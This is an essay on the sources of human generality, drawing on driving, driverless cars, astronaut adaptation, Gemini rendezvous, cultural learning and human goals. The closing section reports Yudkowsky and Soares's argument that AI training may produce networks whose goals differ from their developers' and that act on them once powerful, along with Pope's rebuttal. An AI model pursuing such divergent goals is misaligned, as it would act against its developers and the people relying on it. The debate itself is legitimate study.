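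Telling b from d is harder. A tiger is equally dangerous whether it faces left or right, so it makes sense for the visual system to treat mirror images as the same thing. Children have to unlearn this habit for letters, and many of them write letters backwards at first. The mistake is good evidence for recycling, because a learner with no built-in assumptions about objects would have no particular reason to make it.

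Some skills may be unlike anything the brain already does. Likely examples are seeing through LeCun's shuffled optic nerve and finding the longest route through a set of dots. Such tasks might never feel natural, even with practice. But people can often turn a hard task into one they can manage. Few people can multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, but anyone who has learned long multiplication can do it on paper, one easy step at a time.

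These predictions are useful only if we can tell in advance which circuits are similar enough to a new task. Saying that people can learn to read because they have a suitable circuit is circular if our only evidence that the circuit is suitable is that people learn to read. Saygin's study avoids this problem because it scanned the children at age five, before they learned to read. We have no comparable way to predict whether people will be able to learn an unfamiliar branch of mathematics.

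### Is reuse an alternative to general intelligence?

Neuronal recycling contradicts the idea that the brain is a blank slate that learns everything equally easily, but it is compatible with people learning in many domains and may partly explain how they do so. If one circuit can help with both recognising tools and reading, it is useful for more kinds of problems than it evolved for. Brains may also reuse parts from moment to moment. Sina Tafazoli and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that monkeys use some of the same patterns of brain activity in different tasks.

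But having parts that could be reused isn't enough. In a 2012 study, Jonathan Grainger and colleagues trained six baboons to tell four-letter English words from meaningless strings of letters. The baboons were right about three-quarters of the time and could often classify words they hadn't seen before, so they had evidently learned which combinations of letters are common in English. Baboons therefore have visual circuits that can do part of what reading requires, but they can't read because they have no language to connect the letters to.

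Language may be the most important thing that the baboons lacked, and it could itself be a specialised ability. But people have also connected writing to things other than language, such as music, chemistry and chess moves. A theory that the mind has only special-purpose parts has to explain how people make so many new connections between them. Two proposed explanations are Cosmides and Tooby's scope syntax and general control of working memory. Both would be general abilities, because they would help people with tasks that none of the parts evolved to do.

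## Driving: a new task built to fit human abilities

Cars have existed for only about 140 years, so natural selection cannot have prepared anyone to drive one. Yet most adults can learn to, and they drive much faster than any of their ancestors could run. In *Humans can drive cars*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer recalls sitting in the back seat as a child and wondering if magnets in the road kept the car on course, since adults dropped things and bumped into furniture.

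Driving combines several skills. Each one uses abilities that are much older than cars but also includes something that drivers have to learn.

### What a driver has to do

When people move forward, the scene appears to stream outwards from the point they are heading for, and objects seem to grow as they get closer. Animals that walk, fly or swim can use this flow to steer and to detect coming collisions. Suppose a lorry ahead takes up 2 degrees of the driver's view and its image is growing by half a degree per second. If neither vehicle changes speed, they will meet in about 2 / 0.5 = 4 seconds, whatever the lorry's size or distance. Psychologists disagree about whether drivers use exactly this shortcut, but the flow follows the same geometry at 3 miles per hour and at 70. Learner drivers mainly have to get used to the speed, look further ahead than they do on foot, and learn how far to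 turn the wheel.

In *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, Gibson and Crooks (1938) treated driving as similar to walking, except that the driver uses a tool to move. They defined the field of safe travel as the area ahead that the car can enter at a given moment without hitting anything. This field bends with the road and shrinks when a pedestrian steps out. It contains the minimum stopping zone, the stretch of road the car needs to stop. A driver tries to steer through the middle of the field and keep it longer than the stopping zone.

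With a reaction time of one second and good brakes on a dry road, a car needs about 26 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour and about 78 metres from 60. If the road is clear for 80 metres, a driver at 30 has three times the room needed, while a driver at 60 has almost none to spare. People make similar judgements when they run downhill or walk on ice. To drive, they have to learn how long a particular car takes to stop, and how rain or a heavy load changes this.

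Gibson and Crooks believed that drivers keep the ratio between the field and the stopping zone constant. They expected better brakes to do little for safety, because drivers would leave less room. This may be why driving seems so precarious. *Humans can drive cars* concludes that people can drive "only just barely", since a couple of drinks are enough to make it unsafe. In an American study of several thousand drivers, those with 0.05 per cent alcohol in their blood were about twice as likely to crash as sober drivers, and those with 0.08 per cent about four times as likely. But a comment below the post suggests that people drive as fast as they can manage. If they were better at driving, they would go faster, and a few drinks would still be dangerous. The narrow margin would then result from the speeds people choose, and wouldn't show that driving is close to the limit of what brains can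 do.

Drivers also need a sense of where the car's edges are, which probably draws on the ability to use tools. In 1996 Atsushi Iriki and colleagues found that after monkeys had used a rake to pull in food, some neurons that had responded to objects near the hand also responded to objects near the rake. Something similar may happen in drivers, who can often fit through a gap without calculating its width. But what drivers learn can be quite specific. One commenter on the post, who was used to a motorcycle's hand clutch, found that the skill didn't transfer at all to a foot clutch.

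Predicting what other road users will do relies on the social ability to understand what others can see and what they want. Two-year-olds are already much better than apes at tasks of this kind, at least when the other party is a person. A driver who sees a ball roll into the street can guess that a child may follow, even without having seen this happen before. Learners still have to discover what people tend to do in traffic, such as drifting towards the side of the lane before turning.

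Following rules is also a social skill, which language makes much easier. Human evolution doesn't favour driving on the left or the right, but people are used to adopting the conventions of their group. Once they have memorised the signs and the rules of priority, the rules make other road users easier to predict, since a driver with a green light can usually assume that the cross traffic will stop.

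### Can a teenager learn in 20 hours?

Becoming a competent driver typically takes longer than the 20 hours of practice that Yann LeCun often says a teenager needs to learn to drive. In Britain, the agency that runs the driving test says that the average learner takes about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice. Even then, only about half of all test attempts succeed. Twenty hours might be enough to control a car on quiet roads.

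New drivers also keep improving long after they pass their test. Anne McCartt and colleagues surveyed American teenagers and found that about 5 per cent had their first crash in their first month with a licence, compared with an average of about 2.5 per cent a month over the next eleven months. In Canadian records, crash rates also fell fastest in the first six months. The improvement probably continues for years, since Americans aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers aged 20 and over. Some of that difference must come from age rather than experience, because teenagers take more risks.

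More importantly, the 20-hour figure counts only time at the wheel. By 17, a person has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours and has spent many of them walking, catching things, riding bicycles and watching traffic from the passenger seat. LeCun himself thinks that teenagers learn to drive quickly because they already understand how the physical world works, and so know without trying it that driving off a cliff is dangerous.

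In François Chollet's terms, most of those 90,000 hours count as priors, and leaving them out makes people look far more efficient than they are. But counting all of them as training for driving would also be misleading, because the same years prepare a teenager to cook, play football and work on a building site. If early experience makes thousands of later skills easier to learn, that is a reason to call people general learners, though a driving lesson alone can't show how many skills benefit.

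### Driving lessons for rats and goldfish

Other animals can learn at least part of the task. Crawford, Knouse and colleagues (2020), in *Enriched environment exposure accelerates rodent driving skills*, taught 17 rats (University of Richmond, 2019) to drive small electric cars. Each rat stood in a plastic container on wheels and touched one of three copper bars to steer left, right or straight ahead. The reward was a piece of breakfast cereal.

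According to Smithsonian Magazine, the researchers increased the driving distance as training went on, and the rats learned to steer in different directions to reach the food. Rats that had lived in an enriched environment, with more to explore, learned to drive better than rats from standard cages. They also stayed interested in the car after the rewards stopped. For rats, as for teenagers, experience outside the car seems to affect how well they learn to drive.

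In *From fish out of water to new insights on navigation mechanisms*, Givon, Samina and colleagues (2022) had goldfish steer a water tank on wheels. A camera above the tank tracked the fish. When the fish was close to one of the tank's walls and facing outwards, motors moved the vehicle in that direction. The fish had to reach a pink board on the wall of a three-by-four-metre enclosure, and got a tiny food pellet each time the vehicle touched the board.

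All six fish took part in half-hour sessions, usually every two days. The two whose first routes the researchers published appeared to wander at random. By the end the fish were reaching the board more often and by more direct routes. Givon and colleagues then tested what the fish had learned:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Vehicle starts from a different place | Fish still reach the board, by routes about as direct as before |
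| Boards of other colours added as decoys | Fish ignore the decoys |
| Pink board moved to the opposite wall | Fish first return to the old place, but head straight for the board by the third trial |

The first result shows that the fish had done more than memorise a series of movements. The third suggests that they had learned where in the room the food was, as well as what the target looked like. Givon and colleagues argue that fish may represent space in a way that works on land as well as in water.

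But the fish had a lot of help. They could see the target from everywhere in the enclosure, and could move the vehicle the right way just by swimming towards the target and pressing against the glass. A computer also stopped the vehicle from moving within 20 centimetres of an obstacle, so the fish never had to learn to avoid crashes. They improved with practice, so they did learn something, but the vehicle's designers had made driving similar to swimming. Using copper bars to drive was less like a rat's natural behaviour, so the rats' achievement is probably better evidence of learning.

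These experiments show that an animal doesn't need a human brain to steer an evolutionarily novel vehicle towards a goal. The distinctively human parts of driving are mostly social and linguistic. The rats and fish didn't have to share the road, obey signs or guess what other drivers intended. They also learned through many rewarded trials, whereas a person can learn what a red light means from one sentence.

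### Roads and cars for human drivers

A commenter on *Humans can drive cars* points out that cars "aren't alien technology that we mysteriously happen to be able to operate". People designed them to suit human bodies and minds. The post gives the example of the steering wheel, which converts a large hand movement into a small change in direction, so even a clumsy driver can make fine corrections.

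Engineers did the same with roads. In 1938 Commercial Motor, a British trade magazine, calculated how many vehicles could use a road safely in an hour. The answer depended on drivers' reaction time, which the magazine put at about half a second in most cases and up to a second even for some good drivers. American road designers now allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to notice a hazard and brake, and they shape bends and hills so that drivers can see far enough ahead. Signs have large letters and few words because drivers can't read a paragraph at 60 miles per hour. If a road is too difficult for most people, the authorities can straighten it, lower the speed limit or add a barrier.

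People learned to use cars, but engineers also spent a century fitting cars and roads to human abilities. A design that ordinary people could not learn to use would have failed, so success at driving is weaker evidence of generality than it seems. The engineering is more impressive, because people had to understand their own limits and work around them.

### Driverless cars

Driving doesn't seem to require general intelligence, because narrow systems can do it well. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has run driverless taxis in American cities since 2020, and they appear to crash less often than human drivers do.

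Much of the peer-reviewed evidence comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) compares crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. The greatest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, according to the summary in Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo's driverless total had reached 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, and the company reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

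The most useful check so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body independent of Waymo. The institute released the study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), before peer review. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people don't tell the police about roughly half of their crashes. To make the records comparable, the researchers read the companies' reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported.

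They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the advantage ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human one, but Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo's cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so the Austin figure is weak evidence.

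Driverless cars and human drivers also differ in the kinds of crash they have. In rear-end collisions, human drivers are as likely to hit the vehicle in front as to be hit from behind. Jang estimates that driverless cars hit the vehicle in front only about 12 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind. Jang found no sign in the data that driverless cars cause this pattern by braking suddenly.

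Some critics say the comparison unfairly favors Waymo, Infobae reports, because its new cars with expensive sensors are compared with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They argue that the results may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The crash rates don't show whether the software drives better than a careful person in an equally good car. That question matters less here, because even a system that only matched the average driver would show that a machine can drive without being able to do a person's other jobs.

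Narrow systems don't always succeed. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an open-source driving system in simulation and on a test track. The system passed 6 of 14 tests of basic competence and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. Waymo's project began in 2009 and took more than a decade to produce a public driverless service. People still learn far faster, even counting their childhoods, but their final level of skill no longer distinguishes them from machines on the streets where Waymo operates.

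Those streets are a small part of what people can handle. The IIHS comparison left out motorways because Waymo did not carry passengers on them at the time. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars stay on urban roads the company has already mapped, and IIHS says no vehicle can yet drive itself in all conditions. A licensed driver can hire an unfamiliar car in another country and drive it down a farm track.

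Waymo later began using motorways but paused the service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, as tucson.com reported in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A human driver at an unusual construction site can use knowledge from outside driving, such as what a digger is for, where its operator can see, and what a worker's raised hand means. General intelligence probably helps most in such situations, which are too rare to affect an average crash rate much.

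## Spaceflight: a new environment reached by many people together

Orbit tests how people cope with something new more severely than driving does. Cars are new, but drivers are under the same gravity as their ancestors were. People in orbit are weightless because they and their spacecraft fall around the Earth together, and their ancestors never experienced weightlessness for longer than a jump or a fall.

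### Living without weight

*Cleared for Launch*, a 2026 medical review, reports that 60 to 80 per cent of astronauts get space motion sickness within three days of reaching orbit. In orbit, signals from the inner ear's gravity-sensing organs no longer match what the eyes see. The nausea usually passes in two or three days, although *Reducing motion sickness during simulated astronaut post-spaceflight water landings* notes that it can last up to a week and is one reason for delaying spacewalks.

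Once they have adapted, astronauts may even be harder to make sick than they were on Earth. Nine astronauts on Skylab, an American space station of the 1970s, moved their heads while a chair spun them. According to *Motion sickness*, a research review, they had been highly susceptible to this test before the flight, but it made none of them ill in orbit. *Back to the future*, which revisits the Skylab data, reports that they were immune from the sixth day of the flight.

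Movement adapts less completely. Bunk's *Global Cooperation Enhances Space Flight Research* describes Neurolab, a 16-day space shuttle flight in 1998 with 26 studies of the nervous system. On that flight, Joseph McIntyre and colleagues had astronauts catch a 400-gram ball, an experiment that Faint (2001) summarises in *NeuroWatch*. A device launched the ball downwards from 1.6 metres above the astronaut's hand, at 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 metres per second. The slowest throw takes half a second to arrive on Earth, where the ball speeds up as it falls, but 2.3 seconds in orbit, where it keeps its starting speed.

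A catcher who relied only on the ball's distance and speed would get the timing right in orbit but be late on Earth. People see speed well but acceleration poorly, so on Earth they must allow for gravity in some other way. The astronauts kept making this allowance in orbit, so their arm muscles tensed too early, as if the ball were about to speed up. In later trials, the mistaken movement slowly got smaller and the astronauts added a second movement just before the ball arrived. McIntyre and colleagues suspected that the laboratory's obvious floor and ceiling encouraged people to keep moving as they did on Earth.

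The astronauts knew they were weightless, but this didn't correct their timing. Deliberate imagination seems to work differently. Gravano, Lacquaniti and Zago (2021) asked astronauts to mime throwing and catching a ball as if gravity were present or absent. Even before going to space, they adjusted the speed of the throw and the time of the catch to suit the imagined gravity.

*Effect of Risks, Consequences, and Gravitational Priors on Sensorimotor Coordination* (Opsomer, Vandergooten and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect of gravity was still visible in how 11 astronauts handled objects, even after months in orbit. The astronauts gripped objects more firmly than on Earth, according to Scientific American's *Astronauts’ brains don’t fully adapt to moving in microgravity, new study finds*. Lionel Bringoux, who was not involved in the research, told the magazine that they may simply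 have wanted a larger safety margin.

The results of *Kinematic signatures in reaching movements during spaceflight* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) are harder to explain as caution. Twelve Chinese astronauts on missions of three or six months tried to reach targets on a tablet as fast and accurately as they could. They were as accurate in orbit as on Earth, but slower. Their hands reached a lower top speed earlier in the movement, and then they made corrections. If they had been careful on purpose, the peak should have come later. The astronauts seemed to push off with too little force, as if their arms had less mass than they really did, and they did not adapt.

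What people learn may not carry over to related tasks. *Gravitational influence on human cognition and behavior* (Gaveau, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which blindfolded people practised jumping in simulated low gravity. Their movements adapted, but this did not affect how they judged gravity by eye.

These findings support Yann LeCun's view that people have specialised assumptions they don't notice. They don't show that the assumptions came from natural selection, because every astronaut also grew up with gravity. Philippe Lefèvre, the senior author of the grip study, attributes its results to decades of experience that began in early childhood. The astronauts still hit their targets. They could correct their errors as they went, so they could live and work in orbit for months without fully adapting to it.

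### Slowing down to catch up

Some errors take too many resources to correct as they happen. A pilot who wants to reach a spacecraft further ahead in the same orbit can't just head towards it, as someone chasing a bus would.

A craft in a circular orbit moves at exactly the speed that keeps it at the same height. If the pilot fires the engine to go faster, the craft climbs, and gravity slows it as it rises, like a ball thrown upwards. It also has further to go. The time for one orbit is:

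T = 2π √(a³ / GM)

Here a is the average of the craft's greatest and smallest distances from the centre of the Earth, G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the Earth. Speeding up increases a, so each orbit takes longer.

Suppose a craft orbiting 300 kilometres above the Earth is one kilometre behind its target. Both move at about 7.7 kilometres per second and circle the Earth in about 90 minutes. The pilot thrusts towards the target and gains one metre per second. The craft gets about 400 metres closer in the first ten minutes, then starts to drop back. Its new orbit rises 3.5 kilometres higher on the far side of the Earth and takes 2.1 seconds longer. The target covers 16 kilometres in that time, so after one orbit the craft is 17 kilometres behind.

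To catch a target 16 kilometres ahead, the pilot should slow down by one metre per second. This puts the craft in a lower, shorter orbit, and it gains 16 kilometres on the target in one trip round the Earth. The pilot then speeds up by the same amount to stay alongside. Flying straight at the target works only at very close range, where the craft can arrive before the change in its orbit takes it off course.

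On 3 June 1965, soon after Gemini 4 reached orbit, its commander James McDivitt tried to fly in formation with the spent upper stage of its rocket. When he aimed at the stage and fired his thrusters, it seemed to move away and downwards. He tried several more times. At one point he thought the stage was within 60 metres, while his crewmate Edward White thought it was more than 200 metres away. They gave up early in the second orbit, after using 42 per cent of their fuel, according to NASA's *Gemini IV*.

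In *Gemini*, a collection of documents about the programme, Oberg blames McDivitt's instincts as a jet pilot and notes that he had practised only one rendezvous before the flight. If Oberg is right, part of the trouble was that McDivitt transferred a learned skill to a task where it did harm. But the official mission report, which Oberg reproduces, lists other causes. The stage was tumbling and hard to see, separation had given it an unexpected push, and the crew had to align their instruments at the same time. They considered braking into a different orbit, but chose what the report calls the "brute force" method because they were short of time.

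Buzz Aldrin wrote his doctoral thesis on orbital rendezvous before he became an astronaut. He favoured putting the chasing craft in a lower orbit, where it would steadily gain on the target, and then raising it to meet the target, with small corrections on the way. Many of his fellow astronauts had little interest in the theory and wanted to know where to point the craft and which thruster to fire. Aldrin and the engineer Dean Grimm therefore began turning the mathematics into steps a pilot could follow.

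Grimm persuaded the spacecraft's manufacturer to build a simulator. The crew of Gemini 6, Wally Schirra and Thomas Stafford, practised 50 complete rendezvous in it and learned what to do if the radar or the computer failed. They rejected one procedure, which involved flying upside down, because it disoriented them. The best methods went into charts for the crew to carry. On 15 December 1965, six months after McDivitt's failure, Gemini 6 met Gemini 7 in orbit. All the remaining Gemini flights also achieved a rendezvous, and on the last one Aldrin had to use the back-up charts himself.

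Schirra and Stafford followed a rule that contradicted their instincts, without waiting for those instincts to adapt. They could trust the rule because other people had derived it from laws of motion that Isaac Newton published in 1687. Coping with novelty this way differs from recycling an old brain circuit. People use old circuits to read an equation or a chart, but the actions they take as a result may be unlike anything those circuits evolved for.

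### Who flew to the Moon?

The physicist David Deutsch, in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, calls the brain the only kind of object that "can propel itself into space and back without harm", though no single brain has ever done this. The historian Roger Launius records that NASA's staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, while its contractor workforce grew from 36,500 to 376,700 by 1965. The usual figure for Apollo, about 400,000 people, is roughly the sum of NASA's staff and its contractor workforce.

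Artemis II, which took four people around the Moon in April 2026, also depended on a large workforce. A contractor estimated that suppliers in the Rocky Mountain region alone had over 10,000 employees supporting the mission (David, 2026, *Artemis II pilot thanks NASA for letting him fly Orion by hand*).

Even during a flight, the crew do only part of the thinking. As Apollo 11 descended to the Moon in July 1969, its computer displayed an alarm that Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin did not recognise. Steve Bales, a flight controller in Houston, had to decide whether they should turn back. He relied on a colleague, Jack Garman, who had made a list of such alarms after the controllers misjudged one in a rehearsal. Garman knew that the computer was overloaded but still doing its essential work, and Bales told the crew to go on. Armstrong then steered past a field of boulders, while the computer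 turned his commands into engine and thruster firings.

The division of labour was similar on Artemis II. When the toilet's vent line blocked, Mission Control guessed that waste had frozen inside and turned the craft so the Sun would thaw it, according to NASASpaceFlight's *Artemis II breaks record, conducts lunar flyby* (2026). The astronauts were more useful as observers. Scientists had chosen about 35 lunar features for them to study, and the crew described what they saw to experts in Houston, according to KIOS's *Artemis II astronauts heading home after historic moon flyby* (2026). The pilot, Victor Glover, also practised flying the craft by hand.

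Deutsch could reply that he was talking about a kind of object, and that even 400,000 chimpanzees working together could not reach the Moon. He is right that each person must have some ability that chimpanzees lack. It could be the ability to work things out, or the ability to learn from others what nobody could work out alone.

### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker emphasised reasoning in a 2010 paper on the "cognitive niche", a term John Tooby and Irven DeVore introduced. Plants and animals take many generations to evolve defences against being eaten. People can overcome those defences within a lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect, for example by building a trap or soaking the poison out of a root. Language lets them share what they discover, which makes intelligence even more worthwhile. Pinker thinks people became able to do science by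 applying old concepts, such as space and force, to abstract subjects and combining them in new ways.

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich replied in 2011 that people live in a "cultural niche". In their view, no individual is clever enough to work out how to survive in most of the places where people live. People survive because they copy techniques from others, even ones they don't understand, and small improvements build up over generations.

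Their evidence includes Sir John Franklin's expedition to the Canadian Arctic. In 1845 he set out with two well-equipped ships, which became trapped in the ice near King William Island, and all 129 men died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for generations. In 1903 Roald Amundsen arrived with a small crew and learned from the Netsilik how to make fur clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sleds. He and his men survived two winters on the island.

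The fate of Franklin's men suggests that intelligent adults under pressure can't quickly reinvent what a local culture already knows. It is an imperfect test of intelligence, because there were too many men for such a poor hunting ground and many were probably ill before they left the ships. It also doesn't show how much reasoning the Netsilik's ancestors needed to develop their techniques.

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether technology can improve without anyone understanding it. In their 2019 experiment, people moved weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each person had five attempts and saw the last two attempts of the previous person in the chain. By the fifth person, the wheels were considerably faster, but people's understanding of the physics had not improved.

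Derex's participants could try many wheels with almost no effort or risk. Gemini had only ten crewed flights, and a pilot's natural first move in orbit makes things worse, so copying the most successful pilot would have been a slow and dangerous way to discover rendezvous. Pilots could practice repeatedly in the simulator, but only because engineers had already programmed the laws of motion into it. Spaceflight therefore required the kind of reasoning Pinker describes. The example also supports Boyd and his colleagues, since Aldrin inherited the mathematics and most of his fellow pilots used the results without mastering the theory.

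The two sides differ mainly over how much an individual contributes. This matters for machines that learn from human writing, because they absorb a great deal of human culture before they solve any problem themselves. If most human generality comes from learning what others know, such machines may soon match people on familiar problems but still have difficulty with new ones.

### What should one machine have to match?

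Researchers choosing a human benchmark have to decide which people to use, how many to include, and how much training and inherited knowledge to allow them. In October 1967 two uncrewed Soviet spacecraft, Kosmos 186 and Kosmos 188, docked automatically. An untrained person at the controls would almost certainly have failed, so the machines were superhuman by that standard. After their training, Schirra and Stafford could also bring two spacecraft together. They could do many other things that the Soviet system could not, but neither they nor the system could have built a rocket.

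The choice matters just as much for a far more capable machine. Imagine one that could learn any job on Apollo as quickly as the person who did it. It would easily beat an untrained person, match each expert in that expert's own job, and have more breadth than any of them. But if it could do only one job at a time, it would still fall far short of what the 400,000 people who worked on Apollo did together, as any one of them would.

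The comparison with a civilisation is more complicated if the machine is software, because its owners could run 400,000 copies and give each one a different job. Whether the copies could reach the Moon would depend on how well they divided the work, shared what they learned and caught each other's mistakes. Testing just one copy would reveal little about how well they would work together.

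## Goals that natural selection did not set

The Gemini and Apollo astronauts pursued goals that other people had given them. People also choose their own goals, and some of these seem unrelated to survival or reproduction. Some people take vows of celibacy, and others spend years on theorems with no known use. It may seem strange that anyone wants such things if natural selection shaped human minds.

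### Adaptation executers

What natural selection favours can differ from what an animal wants. In 1992 John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An animal can inherit a trait that helped its ancestors reproduce without knowing or caring about reproduction.

Males of one Australian jewel beetle species try to mate with discarded beer bottles, which are brown, shiny and dimpled like the females' wing cases. The males are attracted to large, shiny, brown things and have no goal of leaving descendants. This attraction worked well for reproduction until people started throwing away bottles.

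An animal could hardly aim at reproduction directly, because it would have to predict how each meal or fight would affect the number of its descendants, and it would not live to see most of the results. Hunger, lust and love of one's children require no such predictions. *The evolution argument sucks*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that genes could not specify an animal that reliably wants something so abstract once it is an adult, whatever environment it grows up in.

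This explains why people don't try to have as many children as possible. It does not settle whether people have acquired new goals or are satisfying old drives in new ways.

### Contraception, celibacy and pure mathematics

Contraception is good evidence that people don't aim at reproduction, but weaker evidence that they have acquired new goals. It lets a couple satisfy the sex drive without conceiving, but that drive is ancient, so this looks like a new way to reach an old goal. Even the wish to avoid pregnancy may be old. A mother who had a second baby too soon might have lost both, so selection could have favoured looking after existing children over having more. The case for a new goal is stronger when people decide never to have children because they would rather travel or write. They know that sex can produce descendants, and they deliberately prevent it. But travel may satisfy curiosity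 and writing may win admiration, and those may be old goals too.

Celibacy is harder to explain as a new way to satisfy an old drive, because a monk or nun must resist one of the strongest human drives. Monasteries offered food, safety and respect, and the monk's family may have benefited too. In 2022 Alberto Micheletti, Ruth Mace and colleagues reported that in Tibetan villages in western China, men with a brother in a monastery had more children than men whose brothers were not monks. Parents there often sent a son to the monastery as a young boy, so his celibacy may have begun as their choice. This explanation works less well for an adult who takes a vow against the family's wishes and keeps it for fifty years. Such a person uses a standard learned from a religion to judge and overrule their own desires.

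Some of the evidence that old drives motivate pure mathematics comes from mathematicians. G. H. Hardy, who was proud that his work was useless, listed the main motives for research as curiosity, professional pride and ambition. All three could be ancient. Curiosity helps any animal that depends on learning, and natural selection could favour pleasure in finding patterns in general. But Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, turned down a Fields Medal in 2006 and a million-dollar prize in 2010, so ambition is a poor explanation of his work. Curiosity is a better one, though it doesn't explain why he was curious about three-dimensional shapes in particular. He got the question from other mathematicians, and only an answer to it would have satisfied him.

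The two readings are therefore compatible. An old drive can supply the motivation for a goal, while culture and experience determine what counts as reaching it. We can test whether a goal is merely a means to some drive by looking at what people do when the two conflict. Someone who did mathematics only for status would give it up if selling houses brought more status. We could always explain Perelman's refusals as a subtler bid for status, but a theory that flexible would fit any behaviour.

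### Can an arbitrary picture become a reward?

Psychologists have studied how a meaningless outcome can start to motivate people. In a standard model of learning from rewards, a learner keeps an estimate, Q, of how good an action is, and revises it after each result:

new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

Here r is the reward and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.2 and Q starts at 0, a reward of 1 raises Q to 0.2, and a second raises it to 0.36. The difference between r and the old Q is the reward prediction error. Activity in brain circuits that use the chemical dopamine closely tracks this error.

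Animals usually learn from food and other things that meet basic needs, or from things they have come to associate with these. In the 1930s John Wolfe got chimpanzees to work for tokens, but only after they had learned that they could exchange the tokens for food. *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can skip this step. Participants learned by trial and error which choices led to good outcomes. A good outcome was sometimes a numerical point and sometimes an abstract image that they had never seen before and that the researchers had just told them was the goal.

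People learned from the images, and brain scans showed reward-like signals in the dopamine circuits. These signals were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep plans in mind, had responded more strongly to the goal at the start. The match with ordinary rewards was imperfect. Molinaro and Collins report in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems* that the prediction-error signal for goal images was not statistically significant in the dorsomedial striatum, an important region, although whole-brain comparisons found no difference between images and points.

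Molinaro and Collins also measured what this flexibility costs. Students had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, so guessing would be right a third of the time:

| Goal images | Students analysed | Accuracy with points | Accuracy with goal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pair on every trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| Same pair throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

The students rarely failed to recognise the goal image, so forgetting the goal explains little of the difference. Keeping a changing goal in mind probably used up working memory that they needed to learn the keys. They also said points felt more rewarding.

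In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) suggest that people make this easier by turning a set of goals into a simple rule. In one experiment, 51 people saw eight shapes, half of which were goals. They were better at learning which keys to press when one feature identified the goals (e.g. all the filled shapes) than when they had to consider shape, colour and filling together. The shapes appeared equally often in both conditions, so familiarity can't explain the result.

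Researchers chose these goals, and people probably pursued them for ordinary reasons, such as wanting to do well, which is a good reason not to treat the images as ends in themselves. Even so, people can learn from an outcome that meant nothing to any of their ancestors, after being told only once that it is the goal. This makes it easier to see how "prove this theorem" could come to guide someone's behaviour for years.

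### Games that people invent

People invent some of their own goals. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, mention a man who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. To study such goals systematically, they put people in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a single-player game. The researchers collected 98 games and translated each into a short program that takes a record of what the player did and returns a score. The program for a simple game might give a point each time the player throws a ball into the bin.

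The games were varied, but people built them from a small stock of parts. Of the 126 structures in the programs, the five most common accounted for 47.5 per cent of all uses, while half of the structures appeared only once. Practical knowledge also limited what people proposed. Their games involved throwing balls and stacking blocks, but nobody suggested stacking balls. These results fit Cosmides and Tooby's idea that people improvise by combining familiar elements in new ways.

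Davidson and colleagues then wrote a program to invent games. It learned to score games by comparing the human ones with scrambled versions of them. It then repeatedly altered and recombined games, keeping the highest-scoring of each type. A hundred other people rated a selection without knowing where each game came from. Their ratings of people's games and the program's games of the same types did not differ significantly on any of the seven measures, which included fun, creativity and how human-like the games seemed. When the program made games of types that no participant had produced, raters found them less human-like and harder to understand.

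The program learned from 98 human examples and produced goals for only one room. It had no curiosity or desire to play, so a system can produce plausible goals without wanting to achieve any of them.

### Do human goals tell us what trained machines will want?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the gap between what natural selection favoured and what humans want as a warning about AI. They argue that selection favoured genes that left more copies, but produced people who want sweet food, sex and friendship, and who use contraception. Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers so that it does better on some measure. Like natural selection, this process acts on results, and many different goals could produce the same good results during training. The network might therefore end up with goals that differ from the developers' and lead to very different behaviour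 in new situations, especially once it is powerful enough to achieve them.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks natural selection and AI training are too different for this comparison to be useful. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he points out that selection changes the genes that set up a brain, which then learns for a lifetime, whereas developers adjust the network itself. A brain that updated only twice a second would make about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection takes one step per generation.

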